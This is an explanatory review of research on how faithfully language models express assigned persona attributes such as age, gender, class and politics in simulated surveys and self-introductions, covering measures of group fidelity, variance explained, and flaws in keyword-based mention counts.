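# How faithfully language models express the persona attributes they are assigned

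## What it means for a model to express an assigned attribute

A persona prompt tells a language model to write or answer as a person with stated attributes, such as age, gender, country, political views or social class. The model might then answer a survey question, write a complaint to customer service or introduce itself as that person. Researchers disagree about how faithful such text is. Some find that persona prompts reproduce the opinions of real groups. Others find that models leave out some of the attributes or caricature them by exaggerating the traits that set a group apart. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as expressing an attribute.

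### Who uses persona prompts, and how they word them

The best-known use of assigned personas is the simulated survey. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher tells the model that it is, say, a 45-year-old White man and a strong Republican, asks it survey questions, and combines the answers from many such personas. The method has spread beyond the social sciences. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), product teams ask simulated users which features to build first, marketers test messages on them, and policy analysts use them to gauge how a population might react.

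In user testing, the persona has a task to complete. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers, including an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, who talk to customer-service agents. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has 44 personas phrase 74 computer tasks in their own words, to test whether an AI agent that operates a web browser serves a retired person as well as an expert. Social simulation needs a whole population of personas at once. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), for example, describes a simulation of online communities on subjects such as gaming and technology. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) notes that text and judgments from personas are also increasingly used to train other models, in place of feedback from people.

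The wording of persona prompts varies. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers, of which 30 address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman") and 14 describe the persona in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"). Four have the model continue an interview in which the interviewee has already given a gender and a race. The attributes usually appear as ordinary description, less often as labelled, questionnaire-style fields, and in four papers only through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez". Some prompts are much longer. The one in *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with "You are a person with the following background and values" and then lists 26 attributes, from age and country to hobbies and criminal record.

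Researchers vary some attributes more often than others. *Whose Personae?*, a review of 63 papers by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, counted gender in 25, age in 19 and political views in 16, but economic status in only five. There is therefore less evidence on class than on gender. Only 35% of the papers discussed whether their personas represented any real population.

Being assigned a persona is different from being told who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's medical or legal advice changes when it is told that its user is, for example, a woman. The model is still acting as an assistant in that test, and a change in its answers may be a fault, whereas a model given a persona prompt fails at the task if its answers never change.

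### Stated, recognisable, or true to the group

Take a persona prompt for a retired cleaner of 68 who lives in Nigeria and has left-wing views. Suppose that a survey asks whether people should pay a little more for electricity if this made the supply reliable, and that most people like her agree a little. (The cleaner and the survey are both invented.) Here is one thing the model might write:

> "I am a retired cleaner of 68 from Nigeria, and my politics are left-wing. I have no opinion on the price of electricity."

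This states every attribute in the prompt. But strike out the labels and anybody could have written what remains, and most people like her do have an opinion. Now compare:

> "I scrubbed the big men's offices until my knees gave out, and still there is no light in Surulere. Let the people who bought our power company pay. Not one naira more from me."

There is no label anywhere in it. A reader who knows that Surulere is a district of Lagos can still work out roughly who is speaking: the knees suggest her age, the scrubbing her work, and the grudge against private owners her politics. The attributes are recognisable without being stated. The answer is nonetheless wrong for the group, since by the invented survey most of its members would pay. A duller sentence does better on that score:

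> "I would pay a little more if the supply became reliable."

It neither states nor suggests anything about the speaker, yet it is what most people like her say.

Xiao and colleagues measure the first of these properties with a mention rate, the share of generated texts that explicitly state an assigned attribute. They count mentions with keyword lists, which do not cleanly separate stating an attribute from hinting at it. "Lagos" counts as a mention of Nigeria and "grandchild" as a mention of old age. "School" can trigger a match for youth when the text is about education. The method misses class most often, because people tend to convey it through a job or a neighbourhood. If the prompt had also called the cleaner lower-class, readers could infer her class from the offices she scrubs, but the keyword count would miss it. Xiao and colleagues therefore interpret a low rate as evidence that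 the models rarely state an attribute, not that they ignore it.

Researchers measure whether an attribute is recognisable by removing its labels and examining the remaining text. Lutz and colleagues deleted from each self-description the demographic words that the model had copied from the prompt, then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to tell the groups apart. Konnelly and colleagues compared conversations by the short sequences of letters they contain. Their score is the probability that two conversations by the same persona resemble each other more than two by different personas do. A score of 0.5 means the personas are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly separated.

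The two teams interpret a high recognisability score in opposite ways. Konnelly and colleagues consider it good, because eight simulated customers who all sound alike test a customer-service agent little better than one would. Lutz and colleagues count it against the model, arguing that there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions can be told apart by race and gender alone. Both readings are reasonable for their purposes, since a customer type such as the frustrated complainer is defined by a manner of speaking, whereas a woman need not write "like a woman". The right level of recognisability therefore depends on how recognisable real members of the group are. High recognisability also does not guarantee that the text sounds human, since Konnelly and colleagues found that personas could follow their specified style and still read unnaturally. *PersonaFactory* (2026) has raters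 judge separately whether a message fits a style without caricature and whether a real person wrote it.

Group fidelity is how closely a model's output under a group's persona matches what real members of that group say, so judging it requires human data. Lutz and colleagues put 100 questions from American opinion surveys to their models and compared the answers with those of the corresponding groups. Each attribute added to a persona reduces the number of matching people. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had ratings from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education, but used no more than two attributes per persona because narrower profiles left too few people to compare with. A survey would have to be enormous to include many 68-year-old left-wing retired cleaners in Nigeria. In practice, group fidelity nearly always means fidelity to a broad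 group, such as women or Black women, and a good result for a broad group is weak evidence of fidelity to the full combination of attributes.

### Variation between groups and within them

The sentence about paying a little more would stop being faithful if the model gave it every time, because most people like the cleaner agree with it but some do not. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes two 67-year-old white women in a nutrition survey who have the same recorded characteristics, but one consumes 800 kilocalories and the other 2,200. A model given only those characteristics cannot distinguish them. Differences like this among members of the same group are within-group variation, while between-group variation is how much the groups differ from one another. A model can get either right while getting the other wrong.

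The usual way to relate the two is the share of variance explained. Chen and colleagues define it as the variation between groups divided by the total variation:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{between-group variation}}{\text{between-group variation} + \text{within-group variation}}$$

It runs from 0, where knowing someone's group tells you nothing about the answer, to 1, where it tells you everything.

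Suppose four left-wing people answer a five-point question with 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four right-wing people answer with 1, 2, 3 and 4. The group averages are 3.5 and 2.5, and the overall average is 3. Variation is a sum of squared distances. Each person's group average is half a point from the overall average, which over eight people gives 8 × 0.25 = 2. The squared distances of individuals from their own group's average add up to 10. Politics therefore explains 2/12 of the variance, or about 17%. Now suppose a model answers 3, 3, 4 and 4 for the left-wing personas and 2, 2, 3 and 3 for the right-wing ones. The group averages are unchanged, so the gap between the groups is exactly right, but the variation within groups has dropped from 10 to 2, and politics now explains half of the variance.

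An inflated share can thus come from groups that differ too much, from members who are too alike, or from both. Using American surveys, Bang and colleagues found both in Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-6.1-Sol. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance as it did among people. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, and the spread within each party was 41% to 91% of the human figure.

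How much of the variance in a model's answers the persona should explain depends on the question. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated this share for people before testing any model. In ten datasets of human ratings, such as how toxic or polite a text is, known facts about the raters explained at most 10.6% of the variance. For the 2012 US presidential vote, known facts about the voters explained about 72%, though these included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. A simulation in which the persona explained 70% of the variance would therefore be about right for the vote but would greatly overstate the persona's effect on politeness ratings.

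A model may also give different answers to the same question under the same persona. More randomness widens the spread of answers within a group, but it does not add differences between the people being simulated. Bang and colleagues note that real respondents mostly repeat their answer when asked again. Xiao and colleagues check for this in free text by having each persona introduce itself three times and calculating how much of the variation in wording lies between personas rather than within each persona's three attempts.

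A model can match the population as a whole and still make any of these errors. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk et al., 2026) gives an example with three groups and three imaginary models, each of which matches the overall spread of survey answers perfectly. The first model gives every group the same answers. The second exaggerates the differences between groups. The third has the right amount of difference between groups but assigns the differences to the wrong groups.

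### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

To score group fidelity on a question with ordered options, researchers compare two distributions: the share of real group members who choose each option, and the probability that the model gives to each. They read the model's probabilities off directly where the system exposes them, and otherwise run the prompt many times and count. The common measure is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It is the probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, weighted by how far it moves along the scale. For a scale with K points, a model distribution p and a human distribution q, Occhipinti and colleagues write it as

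$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j-\sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|$$

At each step along the scale, one adds up the probability so far in each distribution and takes the difference. The largest possible distance is K − 1, when all the people are at one end and all the model's probability is at the other. Dividing by that and subtracting from one gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

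$$s(p,q)=1-\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

An example from Occhipinti and colleagues shows why they prefer this to comparing averages. Four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups average 2.5, although the men nearly agree and the women are split. Given the profile of a man, Llama 3.1 70B assigned the five points probabilities of 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01. The running totals differ from the men's by 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to a distance of 0.35 and give a score of 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. Given the profile of a woman, the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67. With only four raters in each group, the example is more useful for showing how the score is calculated than for judging the model.

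The score can mislead when researchers compare base models with instruction-tuned ones. A base model has only been trained to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, and is the kind used in chatbots. Occhipinti and colleagues tested both versions of 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The base versions spread their probability almost evenly over the five options, while the instruction-tuned ones concentrated it on one or two. An even spread overlaps with almost any group's answers, so it can score fairly well without containing any information about the group. They therefore also checked how often the model's most probable answer was the group's most common one, a measure that ignores spread.

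Xiao and colleagues tested no base models because, they say, these cannot reliably follow a persona instruction. This reason is stronger for their task, which requires staying in character for several paragraphs, than for a rating, which a base model can give by assigning probabilities to five answer letters.

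## The case that persona prompts can reproduce real groups

A language model learns to predict text written by many different people. A sentence that begins "As a lifelong Republican, I" tends to continue differently from one that begins "As a lifelong Democrat, I", so a model that predicts both well must have learned some of the differences between the people who write them. On this view, a persona prompt selects the relevant part of what the model has learned, and the model's answers should resemble those of the people the prompt describes.

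### Algorithmic fidelity in GPT-3

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) presented the best-known version of this idea in *Out of One, Many*. They studied GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They argued that the model contained many biases, each matching a different part of the population, and that the prompt determined which one appeared. Most discussions of bias in such models had treated it as a single property of the whole model. Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within human subgroups.

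Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging whether a language model can reproduce real groups. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text. They should be able to infer the main facts about the persona from the text. The text should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. Across many generated answers, the links between demographics, attitudes and behaviour should match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, and they did not expect the model to reproduce any particular individual's answers.

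Their method, silicon sampling, starts from real survey respondents. For each one, the researchers write a short first-person backstory from the person's recorded characteristics, and the model continues it. This corrects for the fact that internet text overrepresents some kinds of people. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the share of a population that votes a certain way is

$$P(V)=\sum_{B}P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

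The survey supplies P(B), the mix of backstories in the population. The model only has to correctly estimate P(V | B), the chance that someone with a given backstory votes a particular way.

One test used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe each party. A typical backstory given to GPT-3 began "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican" and went on to race, sex, income and age. When then prompted for four words about Democrats, GPT-3 wrote "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Nearly 2,900 people judged a mixture of human and generated lists. They thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, where chance would give 33%. They called about 40% of both kinds extreme, so there was no sign that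 GPT-3 was caricaturing partisans.

The results on voting are better known. Argyle and colleagues built backstories for respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, using up to ten facts about each person, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names after a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for". The candidate GPT-3 rated more likely matched the respondent's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. The correlations between predicted and reported votes were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, on a measure designed for two-way choices. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it cannot have contained the 2020 result.

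However, the backstories included the respondent's party, which strongly predicts how an American votes. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three elections, and between 74% and 82% for weak ones. For independents who leaned to neither party, it was 59%, 62% and 53%. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these people hard to predict. Still, GPT-3's predictions for them had to rely on the other attributes, and were little better than chance. When the researchers removed elements of the backstory in turn, party was the best single predictor. The eight elements other than party and ideology predicted the vote better together than any one of them did alone, which suggests that GPT-3 was combining them.

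Argyle and colleagues also ran a test that covered more than votes. They gave GPT-3 a mock interview containing eleven of a respondent's answers from the 2016 survey and had it fill in the twelfth, which might be the person's race, party or interest in politics. They calculated how strongly each pair of answers was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the human data and in the simulation. The average difference between the two was only −0.026, and the same pairs were strongly or weakly associated in both.

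These results come from GPT-3, which is long obsolete. It was continuing a first-person text, whereas most later studies instruct a chat model to play a role. The idea that one model can stand in for many groups has lasted, as has the practice of checking this against real respondents.

### Averages are easier to predict than people

Newer evidence for the view is strongest for average effects. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. An earlier working paper on this project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues,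 reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, at least as good as that of people's forecasts. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). The same paper notes that correlations were low for differences in effect between groups, such as whether a treatment affected women more than men.

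Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, explain why a model might do well on averages. Suppose a company wants to know what share of women would find an online comment toxic. It can ask some women directly, or it can ask a person or a model to estimate the share. Amin and colleagues treat an estimate as a measurement with error and split its expected squared error into three parts. For the average of k estimates,

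$$\text{error}=\mu^2+\gamma V+\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here μ is the bias, or the average error of the estimates. V is how much individual estimates vary around their average, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimators. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term, so it does not reduce errors that all the estimators share.

The average answer of k randomly chosen women giving their own opinions has no bias or shared error, so its expected squared error is V/k, where V is the variance of individual answers. V is large because women disagree. In an invented example where 60% of women would call a comment toxic, one woman's answer counts as 1 or 0 and has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that always answers 40% is off by 20 percentage points, but its squared error is only 0.04, so matching it would take the average of six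 women's answers.

Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments, each rated by about 55 women and 54 men, and asked models what percentage of each group would call the comment toxic. A single estimate from the GPT models they tested, which included GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-5.1, was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. It was also more accurate than one person's estimate of the percentage, even when that person belonged to the group.

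The argument applies only when human ratings are few, because V/k falls as more people answer, while the model's bias does not change. It also works best for large, broad groups. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot replies, all 16 models tested became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But for several models, error was lower for Generation Z men with no more than a high-school education than for Generation Z as a whole.

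Letting a model reason before it answered could make its estimates worse. For a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned about what the comment said instead of what non-binary people would think of it. It concluded that they were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic, when the real figure was 89%.

The models in these tests answered questions about a group by giving a percentage, which is a good way to answer but doesn't involve playing a persona. A model could therefore pass every test of this kind and still give all its female personas the same opinion. Amin and colleagues make the related point that recovering the full range of opinion in a group is harder than recovering its average.

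A low error does not show that a model distinguishes between groups. Most people agree about which comments are toxic, so a model could give the same percentage for men and women and still score well. Amin and colleagues therefore subtracted the men's figure from the women's for each comment and correlated the model's differences with the real ones. The best result was 0.343, from GPT-5.1 at a moderate reasoning setting. People who estimated the same percentages scored 0.265 when judging their own group and 0.353 when judging the other, so the model did about as well as they did. But on differences between men and non-binary people, people judging their own group scored 0.312, while DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B with reasoning and GPT-5.1 at high reasoning scored between 0.05 and 0.08. This test measures group fidelity better than overall error does, and its results give only modest support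 to the view that persona prompts can reproduce real groups.

### Personality can survive in a life story

The evidence is better for personas with detailed profiles. In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026), the researchers tested whether a real person's personality could pass through a model into a long text and come out again. They call this a round trip, and it has four steps:

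1. 290 people fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire. It measures six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They also complete scales for trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 turns each person's scores, with some biographical facts, into a description of about 1,000 words. The description includes examples of how such a person behaves.
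3. GPT-4.1 plays that person in a life-story interview of 24 turns, running to about 8,000 words.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads only the interview and fills in the questionnaire for the narrator.

The final scores correlated with the people's own scores at 0.750 on average, ranging from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. For comparison, when another sample of people took a longer version of the questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, their scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.92. The correlation was almost as high when Gemini 3 Flash (0.744) or Grok 4.1 Fast (0.740) replaced GPT-4.1. Among the ten story-writing models, Hermes 4 405B had the lowest correlation, at about 0.64.

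A search of about 2.3 million words of the stories found no sentence close to any item on the questionnaire. Wigler and colleagues also removed the biographical facts from the descriptions and had other models match each story to one of five descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast chose the right one 79% of the time, against 20% by chance. Personality showed in what the narrators recounted but hardly at all in the length or structure of their sentences, which varied far less than in the same people's real conversations.

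The prompts also had to overcome a strong default toward honesty-humility. Without a persona, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast all gave themselves the maximum score of 5 on this trait, while the human average was 3.43. In stories by GPT-4.1, the persona prompts removed about 1.4 points of a 1.8-point bias. The correlation of 0.750 does not reflect the remaining bias, because it depends on how people score relative to one another and would be the same if every narrator scored half a point too high.

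This is an easier task than playing "a woman of 68", because the prompt already describes the personality. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the descriptions directly, without any story, the correlation was 0.882, so GPT-4.1 only had to preserve information it had been given. With a bare demographic label, the model has to supply the link between being 68 and being anxious or outgoing. Even a perfect grasp of that link would predict little about an individual, since people of the same age and gender differ so much. The round trip therefore shows that models can carry a described trait through thousands of words, but it doesn't show whether they associate the right traits with each group.

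It also does not show that the stories resemble what these people would have said. Wigler and colleagues had recordings of real conversations for 248 of them, and scored both the conversations and the stories for ten features such as warmth and vulnerability. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.08 for humour to 0.27 for vulnerability. The researchers describe nine of the ten as significant, but only five meet the threshold they set to allow for running ten tests. The conversations lasted three minutes, so weak correlations are unsurprising. A greater concern for fidelity is that earlier studies, using other methods, had recovered personality from people's own words with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.53. Personality may be easier to recover from the generated stories because the interview format encourages self-disclosure, or because the narrators are more typical of their traits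 than real people are.

### Whether more detail makes personas more realistic

If a rich profile works better than a label, adding detail should generally make personas more lifelike. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of this claim in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, arguing that a simulation needs only a sufficiently detailed and realistic profile. They gave a personality test to four sets of 600 personas, all played by DeepSeek-chat V3, and compared how five traits varied with age in each set and among real people. The distance from the human curves was 70.25 for personas the model had expanded from census-style data. It fell to 63.45 when the prompt discouraged idealised answers, to 51.21 when the model wrote the personas as a novelist would, and to 23.75 for fictional characters from Wikidata, an online database.

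Detail was not the only thing that changed across these sets. The drop to 63.45 came from a new instruction, with the same profiles. The largest drop came from replacing profiles written by the model with characters invented by human authors. Extraversion moved away from the human curve over the first three sets, which fits a remark in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) that richer profiles do not improve fidelity uniformly. A cleaner comparison in the same study tested five full personas against versions cut down to little more than age, gender and occupation. The full versions gave more consistent answers over 300 repeated tests and were easier to tell apart, but these results do not show that they were more like real people.

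*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of the profile much better. In the latest version, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each of 1,052 American adults several times, answering the same questions each time but with different information about the person. The table gives the share of its answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, that matched the person's own. None of the profiles contained the answer being predicted.

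| Basis for the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic attributes | 60.4% |
| A short self-description written by the person | 59.7% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

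This is the best evidence that information about a person helps a model predict their responses. Demographic attributes did barely better than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer, and adding a paragraph in the person's own words about their background and personality did not help. Predictions improved when the model had what people had said at length about their lives and opinions, except in games played for real money, where these fuller profiles predicted choices no better than demographics did.

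Simulations built from interviews are often said to predict people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeat their own, for example in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). By the same calculation, the interview-based simulations in the table reach 87%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 75%.

None of this refutes Argyle and colleagues, who claimed that models can reproduce groups, not individuals. A model could misjudge most individual women and still get the distribution of women's answers right. But it does mean that a model's success when prompted with interviews doesn't show that it will succeed when prompted with an age, a gender and a country.

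### What the view predicts about attributes in text

If persona prompts reproduce real groups, a persona should mention its attributes as often as real members of the group do when writing on the same subject. People mention their age or class when the subject calls for it, so the rate might be high in a self-introduction and close to zero in a complaint about a late parcel. Readers should also be able to infer an attribute about as often as they can from human writing. If they can infer it much less often, the model is leaving it out, and if much more often, the model is probably exaggerating it.

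If persona prompts can reproduce real groups, changing one attribute should shift the answers in the same direction and by the same amount as the difference between the real groups, and should leave them unchanged where the groups agree. Personas with the same attributes should also disagree with one another as much as real people who share those attributes do. Simulated surveys often fail these tests, but defenders of the view can reply that many of those surveys gave each persona only a few attributes. If that explains the failures, adding attributes should make the personas differ more from one another and more closely match the people they represent. Some experiments contradict this prediction.

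## The case that models leave out assigned attributes

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* reports that as personas were given more attributes, the models' internal representations of them moved closer together and the personas behaved more alike. The personas started with only an age and a gender, then gained attributes such as education, decision-making style and background.

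A model that acted on only a few of its assigned attributes would produce this result. Xiao and colleagues argue that models do this, keeping the most strongly stereotyped attributes and losing the others. They write on their project page that models "silently discard the rest" of a 26-attribute profile. Their most direct evidence is a count of the attributes that personas state when they introduce themselves.

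### Counting attributes in self-introductions

Xiao and colleagues took their 26 attributes from earlier persona studies. They drew 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or inconsistent, leaving 1,144 personas. They wanted a stress test of whether models preserve unusual combinations of attributes as well as typical ones, so the personas do not represent any real population.

Eight instruction-tuned models played every persona. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3 32B are general-purpose models, while CoSER-Llama-8B, CoSER-Qwen-32B, HER-32B and MiniMax-M2-Her had extra training for role-play. None is close to the strongest models of late 2026. As each persona, the models took a personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced themselves three times. The differences between personas on the personality test were far too large.

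Xiao and colleagues prompted the models to write introductions of at least a few paragraphs, addressed to someone the persona had just met. They asked about the persona's background, values and view of the world, but not about age, class or any other attribute by name. The eight models together produced up to 27,456 introductions. A program searched each text for keywords that matched the persona's assigned gender, country, politics, age group and social class. The researchers did not count mentions of the other 21 attributes. The table gives the mention rates in percent.

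| Model | Gender | Country | Politics | Age | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 96 | 95 | 73 | 43 | 37 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 98 | 91 | 73 | 32 | 38 |
| HER-32B | 93 | 89 | 68 | 35 | 42 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92 | 91 | 63 | 38 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 95 | 73 | 20 | 13 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 91 | 83 | 52 | 27 | 12 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 68 | 86 | 18 | 27 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 73 | 55 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
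| **Mean** | **89** | **86** | **57** | **30** | **23** |

Gender and country have the two highest rates in every model, and class has the lowest in six of the eight. An earlier version of the study also included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. That model followed the same order, but its rate for age was much higher, at 64%, and its rate for class was 41%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that simulations built on such models are likely to underrepresent socioeconomic differences.

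Counting stated attributes is not enough to support that conclusion, because a persona can convey its class without naming it. One of the researchers' own examples also fits poorly with the idea that models discard most of a profile. In an introduction by Qwen3 30B-A3B, a 63-year-old electrician in Chennai says that he is tall, has a speech disorder, writes, does not believe in God, lost his husband and was once arrested. He also states his politics. The excerpt alone covers about a dozen of the 26 attributes. The researchers chose this one text to illustrate a narrative style, and the mention rates cover too few attributes, only five, to show how typical it is.

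### What the keywords match

Xiao and colleagues publish their keyword lists, and comparing them with ordinary English reveals several problems that their paper does not discuss. The problems described below come from this report's analysis of the lists, not from the study, and only a new count of the texts could show how much each one matters.

The gender lists produce many false matches. The list for men includes "he", "his" and "father", the list for women includes "she", "her" and "mother", and the list for non-binary people includes "they" and "their". But people introduce themselves in the first person, so "he" and "she" nearly always refer to someone else. A woman who writes "my mother was a nurse" counts as having stated her own gender, and so does a non-binary persona who writes "they worked hard" about their parents.

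Matches inside longer words may be an even bigger problem. The researchers put a space after the pronouns to avoid partial matches, which suggests that the program searches for strings of letters rather than whole words. A space after "he" rules out "hello" but not "the". If so, a male persona counts as stating his gender whenever he writes "the", the most common word in English, and a female persona counts whenever she writes "other", which contains "her". The 89% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often personas state their gender.

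The politics lists have a similar weakness. Each persona has one of four ideologies, and the keywords for these include "left", "right", "community" and "faith". A persona with the matching ideology can score by writing that she left her village at 18 or tries to do the right thing. The program can also miss a plain statement of ideology. The electrician in Chennai calls himself "left-communitarian", but the keyword for his ideology is "left communitarian", without the hyphen. Unless the program removes hyphens first, his phrase matches only "left", which is on the list for a different ideology.

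For age, the main problem is that the program misses statements. The adult lists contain words such as "twenties", "60s", "retired" and "grandchild", but no exact ages, and "years old" is only on the list for children. In another published example, Llama 3.1 8B plays a French electrician called Pierre, who writes "I'm 62 years old". On its own, that statement would count for a child but not for someone of 62. Xiao and colleagues also say that Llama's introductions follow a fixed order, with name, age, gender and location immediately after the greeting, but the table shows Llama stating its persona's age in only 20% of introductions. It is hard to see how both can be true unless the program misses most of the ages.

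Keyword matching both overcounts and undercounts mentions of class. "Comfortable" counts as a mention of class for a middle-class persona, even one who is described as comfortable speaking in public, and "poor" counts for a lower-class persona in poor health. But the keyword "working class" does not match "working-class", which is how many people would write it before a noun.

The country lists are the most reliable, since they consist mostly of names of countries, nationalities and cities. But even with these lists, a search that matches letters inside longer words would find Brazil's "rio" in "serious" and America's "usa" in "thousand".

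Xiao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the lists are deliberately short. They also point out that ambiguous words inflate the rates for age and class, which means those rates may not be lower bounds. The rates are better treated as rough estimates whose errors differ by attribute. A high rate for country is still credible, but the 59-point gap between gender and age could come largely from the lists.

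The length of the texts also affects the comparison between models. CoSER-Qwen-32B and MiniMax-M2-Her have the lowest average mention rates over the five attributes, at 41% and 38%. They also wrote the shortest introductions, averaging 1.3 paragraphs, while the other six models averaged between 3.5 and 6.9. Across all eight models, average mention rate and average number of paragraphs correlate at 0.91. A short text has less room for facts about the persona, so part of the difference is genuine omission, but it also has less room for accidental matches. MiniMax-M2-Her often wrote stage directions describing the character's gestures instead of the self-introduction the prompt had asked for.

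### How much of the text depends on the persona

A persona's class could affect how it writes even if it never mentions class. Xiao and colleagues therefore also measured how far a persona's three introductions resembled one another in style. They used seven features: the number of words, two measures of how varied the vocabulary is, and the frequency of hedges such as "perhaps", first-person pronouns, positive emotion words and negative emotion words. For each feature they calculated an intraclass correlation:

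$$\text{ICC}=\frac{MS_{\text{between}}-MS_{\text{within}}}{MS_{\text{between}}+(k-1)\,MS_{\text{within}}}$$

Here k, the number of introductions per persona, is three. MS<sub>within</sub> is the variance of the introductions around their own persona's average, and MS<sub>between</sub> is k times the variance of those averages. A result of 1 means all the differences come from the persona, and a result near 0 means they come from chance in generating the text.

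In a made-up example, three personas write introductions that average 200, 250 and 300 words. Each persona writes one text of its average length, one 50 words shorter and one 50 words longer. The variance of the three averages is 2,500, so MS<sub>between</sub> is 7,500, and MS<sub>within</sub> is 2,500. The correlation is (7,500 − 2,500) / (7,500 + 2 × 2,500), or 0.4, which means the persona accounts for 40% of the variation in length and chance for the other 60%.

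Averaged over the seven features, the real figures were 0.51 for Qwen3 4B, 0.41 for Qwen3 30B-A3B, 0.34 for Qwen3 32B and 0.33 for Llama 3.1 8B. The four role-play models were lower, from 0.28 for CoSER-Llama-8B down to 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her. In every model except Qwen3 4B, chance contributed more than the persona did to the variation in style. If a researcher compared one introduction from each of two personas, most of the differences could vanish when the model generated the introductions again.

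This is a weakness for anyone who wants a persona with a recognisable voice, but it is poor evidence that models leave out attributes. A persona could give the same age, job and class in all three introductions and still use "perhaps" once in one and five times in another. The measure also combines the effects of all 26 attributes, so it cannot show which ones have no effect.

Xiao and colleagues calculated which of the five main attributes best predicted a model's use of certain kinds of words. Gender was most often the best predictor. For negative emotion words, however, class was the best predictor in both Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, accounting for 50% and 78%, respectively, of what the five attributes together explained. That total may be small, so the result does not prove that class had a large effect. But it suggests that the two models did not simply ignore class, even though they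 named it in only 25% and 38% of introductions.

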